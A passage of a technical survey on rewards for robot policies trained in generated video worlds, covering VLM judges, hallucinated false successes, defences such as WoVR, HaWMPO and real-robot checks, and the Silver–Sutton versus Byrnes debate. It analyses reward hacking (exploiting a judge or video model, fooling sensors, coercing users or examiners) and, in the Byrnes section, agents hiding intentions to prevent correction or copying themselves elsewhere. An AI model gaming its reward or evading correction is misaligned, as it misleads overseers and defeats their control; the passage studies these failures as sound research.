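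### Artefacts that imitate success

Alzayer, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling*, built a video model that receives the robot's motion as a picture sequence of the arm alone and fills in the rest of the scene. They use Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge the results, and their instructions name three artefacts that it must not credit:

- **Weak or missing contact.** The gripper hovers near the carrot or brushes it for a single frame, and the carrot moves anyway.
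- **Movement after release.** The gripper stops or pulls back, and the carrot keeps travelling towards the plate.
- **A jump.** The video glitches or resets, and the carrot is on the plate in the next frame.

The list of causes that Gemini can choose from also includes an object that vanishes and a gripper that passes through an object.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, describe another fault, which they call first-frame ghosting. Their video model receives the opening frame at every step to keep the scene from drifting. On unfamiliar tasks it relies too heavily on that frame and draws objects in their original positions in later frames. A carrot that the robot has moved then reappears on the table. This usually makes a success look like a failure, but it would make a failure look like a success if the instruction were to put the carrot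 back. They reduce the effect by adding more and more noise to the opening frame as the rollout goes on.

### Naming the cause before the verdict

Gemini must first state whether the robot caused the outcome and pick a mechanism, such as "robot_grasped", "teleported" or "autonomous". It then gives the success verdict, followed by whether the gripper touched the object and a realism score from 1 to 5. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so the verdict depends on the cause it has already written. If the verdict came first, Gemini could decide from the final frame and then choose a cause to match. Gemini also receives all 81 frames of each clip, so a jump can't fall between sampled frames.

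Some real successes count as failures under these rules. Gemini has to fail any attempt in which the object reaches the goal only after the gripper has let go. This rule suits closing a toaster door, but a robot that drops the carrot onto the plate from a centimetre above would fail too.

Alzayer and colleagues don't report how often Gemini's verdict on a clip matched the true outcome. They report a correlation of 0.982 between policies' success rates in the generated video and in RoboCasa, an ordinary simulator, but according to the main text, people scored those rollouts by hand, though an appendix describes the scoring as automated. The success rates in the video were consistently too high, even though the scorers counted progress without contact as failure, so some of the excess probably came from clips with no visible fault.

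A planning experiment tested Gemini's judgment indirectly. A policy proposed ten action sequences for each of ten scenes per task, the video model generated a clip of each sequence, and the simulator ran the one Gemini ranked highest. Success rose with the number of candidates, but a fairly inaccurate judge could produce that result. Suppose 30% of the candidates would truly succeed, and Gemini accepts 70% of those and 10% of the others. Choosing from ten candidates then succeeds about 73% of the time, although a quarter of the accepted clips are false successes.

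They also didn't test the prompt without the three warnings or with the answers in another order, so the format is sensible but no ablation supports it. A policy trained on these verdicts would be rewarded for replacing obvious artefacts with convincing ones, in which the fingers visibly touch the carrot but would have lost their grip on it in reality.

### False successes without a visible fault

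In *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, the video generator Wan2.2 was instructed to show a robot failing to lift a milk carton. It instead generated a clean grasp and lift, with no artefacts and no change in the carton's appearance. The benchmark's judge marked the clip as wrong only because the instruction specified a failure. A judge that just checked whether the robot lifted the carton would have marked the clip as a success.

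The error can also occur only at the end of a clip. *WMPO* (2025) shows a robot trying to fit a square block over a stick. The generated frames are accurate until the last one, which doesn't show the block getting stuck. Such cases were rare on its validation set.

The most direct defence is to correct the generator. *DreamTrue* (2026) adds a stage of counterfactual training, which teaches the generator what different actions would have caused, and tests the result on 240 action sequences from four robot policies. People labelled the outcome shown in each generated clip, which rules out errors by an automatic judge. The average error in a policy's estimated success rate fell from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Based on lines fitted to the results, a policy that truly succeeds in 10% of attempts would appear to succeed in about 18% with the baseline model and 9% with DreamTrue.

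Lower optimism can also be a bad sign. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), training on fresh policy failures cut optimism by 12.4 points but lowered the predicted value of successful actions as well as failing ones. A cruder version labelled every replay with perturbed actions a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. On new data, the gap between the values of good and bad actions was 0.103 for this version and 0.282 for the study's own method, which checks each outcome. Even the study's method gave no statistically established benefit when the robot used it to choose among candidate actions.

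*WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and found that even the one that tracked success rates best had gaps in reproducing the kinds of failure and the conditions that cause them. This matters for training because a policy needs to experience the failures it would have in the real world.

### Shorter rollouts in WoVR

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, accept that the video model will hallucinate and try to limit how far its errors build up. They start some rollouts from recorded frames just before the moment when the starting policy typically fails, much as MBPO branches short rollouts from real states. If that moment is frame $T$, the video model begins with

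$$[\,o_0,\; o_{T-3},\; o_{T-2},\; o_{T-1},\; o_T\,]$$

instead of five copies of the opening frame $o_0$. To practise a grasp, the model no longer has to generate the whole approach first. Jiang and colleagues set one $T$ for each task, so nobody has to pick frames by hand.

They also count the steps in each rollout only up to its first success. Their GRPO objective is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)\right].$$

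Here $G$ is the number of rollouts, $T_i$ the number of steps that count, $\rho_{i,t}$ the new probability of an action divided by its old one, and $\hat{A}_i$ the rollout's advantage within its group. Dividing by $T_i$ gives every rollout the same total weight. If a rollout from a late frame succeeds after 32 steps and one from the beginning succeeds after 160, each action in the shorter rollout counts five times as much.

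Stopping at the first success keeps later drift out of training. But WoVR's usual judge is a small image classifier that scores only the newest generated frame and reports success at a probability of 0.5 or more. A carrot that appears on the plate for one frame would therefore earn the reward, even if it vanished in the next. The persistence rules for game menus prevent this error. Jiang and colleagues didn't test the stopping rule separately.

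The other main defence is to update the video model after the policy improves. The model is first trained on 1,500 rollouts of the starting policy, and the policy is then improved inside it. Next, 1,000 real rollouts of the improved policy are collected and used to train the video model further. In these experiments, the "real" environment is the LIBERO simulator.

| Version | Spatial | Object | Average |
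|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 63.6% | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| No refresh, 1,500 rollouts | 75.4% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| No refresh, 2,500 rollouts | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.5% |
| Refresh, but no late starts | 81.6% | 77.8% | 79.7% |
| Full method | 84.2% | 80.8% | 82.5% |

With the same amount of real data, the refresh adds 5.0 points to the average, and the late starts add 2.8 points. The Spatial and Object percentages are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 test attempts per suite. If so, the gain from the refresh is about 2.8 standard errors, while the gain from the late starts is about 1.6 standard errors and could be chance. Most of the improvement over the starting policy occurs without the refresh or the late starts.

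The training curves show why the refresh helps. Before the refresh, success in the generated world could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind, as one would expect if a growing share of the successes were false. After the refresh, the two curves moved closer together.

Average success over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on one physical robot and from 15.5% to 28.9% on another. To save time, Jiang and colleagues skipped the refresh in these experiments and instead trained the video model on rollouts from several saved versions of the policy, so these results don't show whether the refresh helps.

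Late starts discard no successes, but they need recordings that reach the difficult part of the task. They reduce simulator error that accumulates gradually, but do little about a false grasp that the model generates as soon as the fingers close. A policy could still learn to cause such a grasp, and the length rule would give extra weight to each action in that rollout.

### Reduced rewards in HaWMPO

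Chen and colleagues estimate how unreliable each generated clip is and reduce the reward accordingly. To get training data for the estimate, they generate eight-frame clips from recorded actions and compare them with what the camera recorded. Three measures cover appearance, depth and motion, and a fourth scores image quality without a reference. After scaling each measure $q_m$ to run from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), they compute a target

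$$h = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4} q_m .$$

A network learns to predict this number from the generated frames, the actions, the current frame and the opening frame. During policy training it needs no real footage. If $H$ is its average score for a block of actions and $R$ is the judge's reward, the policy receives

$$\tilde{R} = (1-\alpha H)\,R .$$

Like MOPO's penalty, this discount targets simulator error, but it only reduces rewards that the judge has granted. A failure receives 0, and at $\alpha = 0.3$ even a completely hallucinated success receives 0.7.

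GRPO's rescaling changes the penalty's effect. Suppose a group of eight contains two sound successes with $H = 0.1$, two hallucinated successes with $H = 0.9$ and four failures.

| Advantage in the group | No penalty | $\alpha = 0.3$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound success | +0.94 | +1.18 | +1.61 |
| Hallucinated success | +0.94 | +0.66 | −0.37 |
| Failure | −0.94 | −0.92 | −0.62 |

At $\alpha = 0.3$ training still encourages the hallucinated behaviour, though less strongly than the sound one. If a hallucinated clip is the only success in its group, the rescaling removes the penalty, and the clip gets the same +2.47 as a sound one would. If all eight attempts pass, their rewards differ only in the hallucination score. The rescaling then enlarges those differences to the usual size for any positive $\alpha$, so the policy has an incentive only to satisfy the detector by lowering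 that score.

The same weakness appears without rescaling in the earlier example, which compares an honest policy with one that triggers a blurred carrot. The penalty would have to remove about 35% of the artefact's reward for the honest policy to score higher, but with $\alpha = 0.3$ it can remove at most 30%.

Chen and colleagues compared the network's scores with human labels on 50 clips. The network scored a hallucinated clip higher than one without hallucinations about 94% of the time (95% interval, 86% to 99%). This is a good result, but the clips came from LIBERO trajectories rather than from a policy trained against the detector.

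| LIBERO suite, after 200 training steps | No penalty | $\alpha = 0.3$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69.2% | 77.2% | +8.0 |
| Object | 49.6% | 52.2% | +2.6 |
| Goal | 64.0% | 61.6% | −2.4 |

The penalty improved results on Spatial at every checkpoint, with the largest gain, 11.6 points, after 80 steps. On Object, results at 120 steps were 1.4 points lower with the penalty than without it. On Goal, a stronger penalty worked better, and $\alpha = 1$ reached 66.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to worse hallucination in that suite's rollouts, but they could find the best $\alpha$ only by testing the policies outside the generated world. Ha and Schmidhuber had the same difficulty with temperature.

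The evidence on hardware is limited. In 40 attempts each on a G1 robot, the starting policy succeeded 27 times, a version of WoVR without the refresh 29 times, and HaWMPO 32 times. The difference between the last two could easily be chance.

HaWMPO keeps every clip, but a valid success in an unusual-looking clip gets too little reward. The network stays frozen while the policy changes, and nobody has shown how accurate the network remains after long training.

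### Replays and several judges

Wang and colleagues check each success by generating the video a second time. When their judge, an unmodified Qwen3-VL, passes a rollout, they rerun the same actions through the video model with new random noise. If the judge fails the new clip, they drop the rollout from its group. They compare verdicts rather than pixels because two clips can differ in harmless ways.

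If errors were independent between the two clips, requiring both to pass would raise the share of rewards that go to real successes from 27% to 72%. This assumes the judge from the earlier examples, which accepts 70% of successes and 10% of failures, and a policy that succeeds in 5% of attempts. Only 49% of successes would earn a reward, down from 70%, and each first clip the judge accepts would require generating a second.

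A false success caused by bias in the video model will usually happen again when the actions are replayed in the same model. If the model shows a carrot rising in 98% of near misses, about 96% of near misses will pass both the original run and the replay. Longer training would favour these repeatable errors, because the replay removes the others. Replaying the actions in a separately trained video model could catch errors that only one model makes, but not a success bias that both learned from similar demonstrations.

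Wang and colleagues report that their whole system, including the replay, raised success by 8.9% on LIBERO and by 21.7 points on physical robots. These figures don't measure what the replay contributes by itself.

Using several judges can reduce judge error but not simulator error, because they all watch the same clip. The clearest evidence that a panel can still fail comes from language models solving maths problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the average rating of four models as the reward. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, and accuracy improved at first, but with further training accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. One of the four evaluators was the model being trained, so the panel wasn't fully independent.

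*Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) evaluated code that draws physics animations using 4 to 12 questions per scenario, a vote among several VLMs, and different VLMs for training and testing. After reinforcement learning, people agreed with the VLMs on 86.9% of the larger model's outputs, and manual checks found no clear sign of reward hacking. These results support combining the three measures but do not show how much the voting contributed. They are also limited evidence about hallucinated footage, because the videos came from executed code.

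Fine-tuning a judge on generated frames can address both errors if the labels come from the true outcomes. Zhang and colleagues trained a judge with such labels, using matched simulator and Prophet rollouts. The judge needs new matched rollouts as the policy changes, because the policy can move to behaviour not covered by the judge's training data.

### Withholding a verdict

A judge could also decline to score a clip that the video model has corrupted. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. Its judge looks for video errors mainly in the wrist camera's view, where they are easiest to spot, and scores task progress from 0 to 5 in the two fixed views. If the robot picks up the right object and the object then disappears, the attempt keeps its partial score instead of counting as a plain failure.

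Giving partial credit if the judge attributes a failure to the video model reduces missed successes when developers compare policies. Across eight policies, the scores had a correlation of 0.989 with results on real robots. If partial credit were used as a training reward, a policy that often grasps a carrot and then drops it could score better by making the carrot vanish just after the grasp, provided the judge attributed the disappearance to the video model.

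Full abstention, in which training ignores the flagged clip, avoids penalising sound attempts that the detector flags by mistake, but it is a weaker defence than a zero reward. In the example with the blurred carrot, a detector that gives artefacts a reward of 0 has to catch 35% of them for the honest policy to earn a higher average reward. A detector that drops them has to catch about 71%, because the average then covers only the remaining attempts.

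A judge that abstains needs a reliable signal of when the video model is uncertain. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) trains a video model to output a calibrated confidence for each small part of every frame, and tests calibration and the detection of unfamiliar situations on robot data. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) develops three predictors of rollout error and reduces the error with targeted data collection. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) ends rollouts when uncertainty is high, but while training the world model rather than the policy. All three methods could be used in a judge that abstains, but none of their results shows that a policy trained on the clips left after abstention would work better. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about checks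 of model support in general.

### Checks against real rollouts

Periodic rollouts on the real robot are the hardest defence to get round, because a policy can't pass them by exploiting the video model. In the blurred-carrot example, ten attempts would usually expose the problem. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time has about a 1% chance of succeeding two or fewer times in ten, compared with 93% for a policy that succeeds 10% of the time. Reliably detecting a smaller decline, from 60% to 50%, takes nearly 400 attempts with each version of the policy.

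Real rollouts can also correct errors in the video model. WoVR uses them to refresh its model, and Liu and colleagues use them in a second round to retrain both the video model and its reward head. WoVR's ablation is the best evidence for the approach because it kept the amount of data fixed and changed only which policy supplied part of it. Between refreshes, the policy can still exploit the current model's errors.

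Other systems mix real and generated experience throughout training. *WorldSample* (2026) generates extra transitions from real robot rollouts and controls which of them enter training and when, to limit hallucination and inflated value estimates. It reports 28% higher success and 59% fewer training steps than its baselines. *AcceRL* (2026) alternates real rollouts with generated ones that start from the real states. Its reward for each generated step is the change in the estimated probability of success,

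$$\hat{r}_t = M(\hat{o}_{t+1}) - M(\hat{o}_t).$$

Without discounting, these rewards sum to the final estimate minus the first. A policy therefore can't collect extra reward by moving the carrot on and off the plate, but it still earns the full amount if the carrot jumps onto the plate in the generated video and stays there.

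## Rewards from the environment or from a model's judgment

Occasional trials on a real robot can correct a generated world, but between trials a model's judgment still determines which behaviour is rewarded. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that rewards based on human judgment limit what an agent can learn. They mostly discuss language models trained on people's ratings, but the argument also applies to a robot whose rewards come from a model's judgment.

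### How a rater's opinion can cap an agent

An expert rater usually scores an agent's output, such as health advice or a proposed experiment, before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement because the score reflects what the expert expects to happen.

When the reward is an expert's judgment of a plan, training favours the plans the expert rates highly, so a strategy that works better than the expert expects gets no credit for the difference. Suppose a robot can move a carrot to a plate by grasping it, which works 80% of the time, or by scooping it up with a spatula, which works 95% of the time. A rater who has never seen anyone scoop reads both plans and gives the grasp 0.8 and the scoop 0.3. Training on these ratings makes the robot abandon scooping, and further training on them won't bring it back. Silver and Sutton call this limit "an impenetrable ceiling" on the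 agent's performance.

A grounded reward comes from measuring what the action did. A scale under the plate registers the carrot's weight however the carrot got there, so scooping earns more reward over many attempts, even if nobody understands why it works. About 70 attempts with each method would usually be enough to show the difference. People can also give grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and saying whether it was tasty. An expert's rating of the recipe isn't grounded, because it only predicts how the cake will turn out.

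The best evidence that an exact reward can take an agent past human judgment comes from games and mathematics. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. But in both cases a program could determine exactly whether an attempt had succeeded. Silver and Sutton concede that the earlier game-playing agents never moved on to open-ended problems whose rewards seem ill-defined. These examples don't show that most goals have an exact reward.

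The ceiling is also less of a problem for a success detector that watches the attempt to the end. A VLM that would have rated the scooping plan badly can still mark the attempt as a success once the carrot is on the plate, since recognising a result is easier than predicting it. The ceiling is more of a problem for rewards based on resemblance to expert recordings, because scooping the carrot doesn't look like the grasp in the recordings.

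### A reward function that the user steers

Silver and Sutton list dozens of measurable quantities that could serve as rewards, including cost, exam results, sales and energy consumption. No single quantity covers everything a user might ask for, so they propose a neural network that outputs a reward based on the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or return exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish.

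In a simple version, the reward is a weighted sum of measured signals $m_1, \dots, m_n$, with weights $w_i$ that depend on the goal $g$:

$$r_w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(g)\, m_i .$$

Learning then happens on two levels,

$$w^{*} = \arg\max_{w}\, U(\pi_w), \qquad \pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_{w,t}\Big],$$

where $U$ is the user's feedback, such as how satisfied they are. The inner level needs a lot of data, which the environment supplies. The outer level adjusts the weights and may need only occasional feedback from a person.

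People's opinions still affect the reward in this scheme, but by determining which measurements count rather than by scoring each attempt. A wrong weight therefore affects more than a wrong verdict on one clip, because it distorts every reward until someone notices. Silver and Sutton respond that the user can correct the weights along the way. For example, if people showed concern about an agent told to make paperclips, its reward would be changed before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and they present the scheme as a sketch, without testing it.

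### Measurements can be gamed too

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that a reward can come from the environment without measuring what the user wants. An agent can therefore hack a grounded reward. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can strap the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on a Spanish exam, the agent can bribe or threaten the examiner. If it includes the user's feedback, the agent can force the user to give good feedback.

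The same thing can happen with the carrot. A gripper pressing on the plate can produce the same scale reading as a carrot. Each patch blocks one trick, but the next one then becomes the best available. For example, if the developer requires the arm to be clear of the plate when the scale is read, the robot might leave a spoon there instead.

Byrnes argues that the two-level scheme doesn't help. He imagines a reward function with 100 measured inputs and one weight for each, and claims that every choice of weights would lead a powerful agent to dangerous behaviour, so the outer level would have no safe option to choose.

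Byrnes also doubts that people can keep correcting the reward. Developers now train an agent, look at what it does, fix the reward and train again. He expects this to work for quite a while, then fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it, for example by hiding its intentions.

How well this reply holds depends on how capable the agent is. For today's robot arms, the claim that every reward function is bad is too strong, since policies trained on a simulator's success check do get better at the task, and a developer can unplug an arm that leans on a scale to earn reward. For agents that can foresee and resist correction, Byrnes supports the claim with an argument but no experiment, and Silver and Sutton's sketch doesn't answer that argument.

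Byrnes's reply doesn't support using judges either. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he expects such failures to become common again because reward functions are written in code and not in natural language. A VLM given its goal in natural language would probably not count a gripper leaning on a plate as a carrot, but it is then part of the reward function, and Byrnes holds that adding a learned component changes how agents game the reward without stopping them. Luo and colleagues' robot, which learned to open the wrong drawer because its judge scored that highly, fits this view.

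The two sides also disagree about whether the ceiling is bad. Silver and Sutton want agents to find effective strategies that people don't yet understand. Byrnes points out that other Google DeepMind researchers, who work on a training method called MONA, say such strategies should be avoided. Someone who can't follow a strategy can't easily tell whether it is a brilliant solution or a way of exploiting the reward. Byrnes finds MONA too limiting and thinks general AI probably requires long-term goals, though he regrets this.

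### Goals without a sensor

A more practical reply is that many goals have no sensor to measure them. Exam results exist because someone wrote an exam, but no instrument measures whether a towel is neatly folded or a room is tidy. *SIMA 2* says that reinforcement learning research long avoided the questions of which goal to pursue and how to measure progress towards it, and that open-ended worlds make both unavoidable. The SIMA Team used Gemini to choose the goals and measure progress.

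*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 150 verifiers of robot policies, from human raters to safety filters, and describes a trade-off between availability and credibility. Availability is how few resources a verdict takes, how early in an attempt it arrives and how often one can ask for it. Credibility is how strongly a high score indicates success at the task.

Human verdicts most closely reflect a task's intended goal, but they are slow and expensive. Learned judges can score every frame of almost any task, though their accuracy depends on how closely the footage resembles their training data. Signals that a policy or world model already computes, such as its own uncertainty, are the easiest to obtain. They measure properties of the model rather than task success, so a failure that resembles the policy's training data can get a good score.

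Written rules seem to escape the trade-off only when the state is easy to obtain. LIBERO's success check reads object positions from the simulator, so it is exact and takes almost no compute. On hardware, a camera can only estimate those positions, so the hard part is finding out the state, not applying the rule. The trade-off also only orders broad families of methods, and no one has measured it as a curve.

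A judge's verdicts need to be more credible when they serve as training rewards than when they rank finished policies. If the finished policies weren't trained on the judge's scores, its errors tend to average out. Training, however, searches for whatever scores highly, including behavior the judge scores wrongly. Policies trained on rather inaccurate judges have still improved on real robot arms, so Wan and colleagues go too far in saying that one rare region of wrong scores makes a score unusable for training. But a judge that is easy to query thousands of times does make the problem worse, because the policy gets thousands of chances to learn its mistakes.

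Training can also invalidate an error margin that a developer calibrated on rollouts with known outcomes, because the margin holds only while the distribution of rollouts stays the same, and training can change it.

Wan and colleagues suggest a measure of how much of a reward gain is real. The developer scores the first and last versions of the policy with the training judge and with a panel of judges that had no part in training, then reports

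$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}},$$

the panel's gain divided by the training judge's gain. A ratio near 1 means the panel confirms the gain, and a negative ratio means the policy got worse while its reward rose.

The ratio can be good even when an unwanted behavior becomes more common. In the earlier lollipop example, the judge's pass rate rose from 25% to 69% and true success rose from 20% to 66%, so a panel that made no errors would give a ratio of 46/44, just over 1. But visits to the wrong jar rose from 10% to 33% of attempts, so the developer would also need to count failures by type. And if the panel watches generated video, it can confirm a success that the same actions wouldn't produce in reality.

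### Measuring a predicted consequence

In a generated world, a video model predicts the consequences of the agent's actions, so even a perfect state readout measures those predictions, not what the actions would really have done.

Silver and Sutton object to rewards that people decide without measuring an action's effects. They do count measurements from a materials simulator, such as tensile strength, as grounded, even though these are predictions. A reward in a generated world also rests on predictions, since no real carrot moves, so whether it is grounded is a matter of degree. It depends on how well the simulator has been tested on the cases the agent will try, and a video model has usually had little testing on movements missing from its training recordings.

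Their proposal also includes a world model that predicts the effects of actions, including the reward. But the agent keeps acting in the real world, and its experience keeps correcting the model. An agent that trains only in scenes generated from text prompts has no real-world experience to correct the model.

The lack of correction is most harmful when the agent is meant to discover methods that no rater would have thought of, which is the main promise of grounded rewards. A video model trained on recordings of grasps has little information about scooping. It may generate a carrot that slides off the spatula every time, so the agent never learns to scoop, or one that stays on at any angle, so the agent learns a scoop that fails on a real table. What the agent can discover is then limited by the generator's training data instead of the rater's imagination. When training produces a new method,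 only a real trial can show whether it works or just exploits an error in the generated world.

Training here requires what Wan and colleagues call outcome preservation, which means that a generated rollout should end in the same success or failure as the real attempt would have. When there is no real attempt for comparison, they describe a person judging from the video, but that person can still miss a simulator error that looks ordinary.

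### Reward sources in order of real measurement

Since the difference is one of degree, it helps to order reward sources by how much real measurement goes into them.

| Source of the reward | What someone measures | What remains a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor on a physical robot | The result of every attempt | Nothing about the attempt, though the sensor may measure the wrong thing |
| A game's own score | The result of every attempt in the game | Whether the skill works outside the game |
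| Reward head trained on real rewards | The results of recorded attempts | The result of each imagined attempt, and its reward |
| State readout in a generated world | Positions in the examples used to fit the readout | What the actions cause |
| Judge watching generated frames | Often nothing for the task at hand | What the actions cause, and whether it counts as success |

A game's score comes second because the game's code defines the goal. If the aim is to play that game, the score is as valid a measure of success as any sensor reading. A physics simulator's success check is equally valid for tasks in the simulator, but its validity for a physical robot depends on how well the simulator models contact and friction.

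A reward head ranks above a readout because it learns from the actual outcomes of actions. It can learn that a certain gripper path tends to miss even when the generated frames are unclear, whereas an accurate readout reflects whatever the frames show. But the readout may work better on a new task. A carrot's position means the same thing in any task, so a programmer can write a new rule without collecting new rewards.

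A source can also move up the order. DreamerV3's reward head keeps receiving true rewards as the agent plays, while Dreamer 4's receives none beyond those in the recordings. Zhang and colleagues trained a judge on generated clips labelled with the simulator's true outcomes, which puts it close to a reward head. Without such labels, a developer may not know how often the judge is wrong. Wan and colleagues audited 13 resources that the field uses to establish that a verifier works. Only WorldEval and WorldGym lacked an error measurement for the kind of data their verifier scores, and both score generated rollouts. This is slightly unfair to WorldGym, since Quevedo and colleagues report accuracy on generated clips, though the origin of the labels is unclear.

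More measurement doesn't guarantee a better policy. On the eggplant tasks, Sharma and colleagues' policy trained on GPT-4o's verdicts did much better on a real arm than the one they trained on rewards from a physics simulator's state. But a source higher in the table gives a score that is easier to interpret. A rise in a sensor's average reading means the robot is getting more of whatever the sensor measures, while a rise in a judge's average score on generated video may mean that the policy has improved or that it is exploiting the video model or the judge.

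### What a judge can do that a sensor can't

An agent trained only on measured rewards can learn only the goals that someone has found a way to measure. This is a serious limit in generated worlds, whose main attraction is that a sentence can create a new scene. If every scene needed its own sensor or code to detect success, the supply of tasks would again depend on engineers, whereas a model acting as judge needs only a sentence describing the goal.

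The limit a judge places on performance may also be far above the agent's current level. Silver and Sutton are concerned with superhuman performance, but a robot that drops the carrot in four attempts out of five can still learn a lot from a judge that recognises ordinary success. FailBench suggests that recognising ordinary success is already difficult for current judges, so for now their errors are probably a bigger obstacle than this limit.

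Judges can also give reasons. The blog essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* agrees that measured signals are needed but argues that people also learn from each other through language. Training on a judge's score makes little use of the judge's reasons. World-Gymnast's policy, for example, learned from GPT-4o's 0 or 1 but not from the reasoning that preceded it.

A judge can penalise how a robot completes a task as well as reward the result. The scale under the plate gives the same reading whether or not the robot knocks a glass off the table on the way. According to Wan and colleagues, policies that complete more tasks are not safer across the benchmarks that measure safety separately from task success. A developer could add a sensor for each kind of damage, but would have to think of each kind in advance. A judge instructed to "fail any attempt that damages something" might catch the glass,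 a torn curtain and a scratched table, though its accuracy on each would need testing.

A judge that rates a plan before the agent acts can also prevent a broken glass, whereas a measured penalty comes only after the glass has broken. Byrnes makes a similar point about plans such as an agent copying itself to another computer, where correcting the agent afterwards comes too late. In a generated world, the robot can instead break the glass in the video and learn from that without breaking a real one. This works only if the video model shows the glass breaking, despite its bias towards showing success.

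Penalising the means can bring the ceiling back, because a judge may mark down the scoop just for looking odd. A developer can reduce this risk by measuring the end and letting the judge only subtract for harm:

$$r = m - \lambda h .$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the scale registers the carrot, $h$ is the judge's estimate of the harm done, from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A mistaken judge can lower the reward for a good attempt, but it can't make a missed carrot count as a success. The robot might still learn to do damage where the camera can't see it. In a generated world, $m$ would have to come from a readout or a reward head, so this reward would protect against false successes from the judge but not from the simulator.
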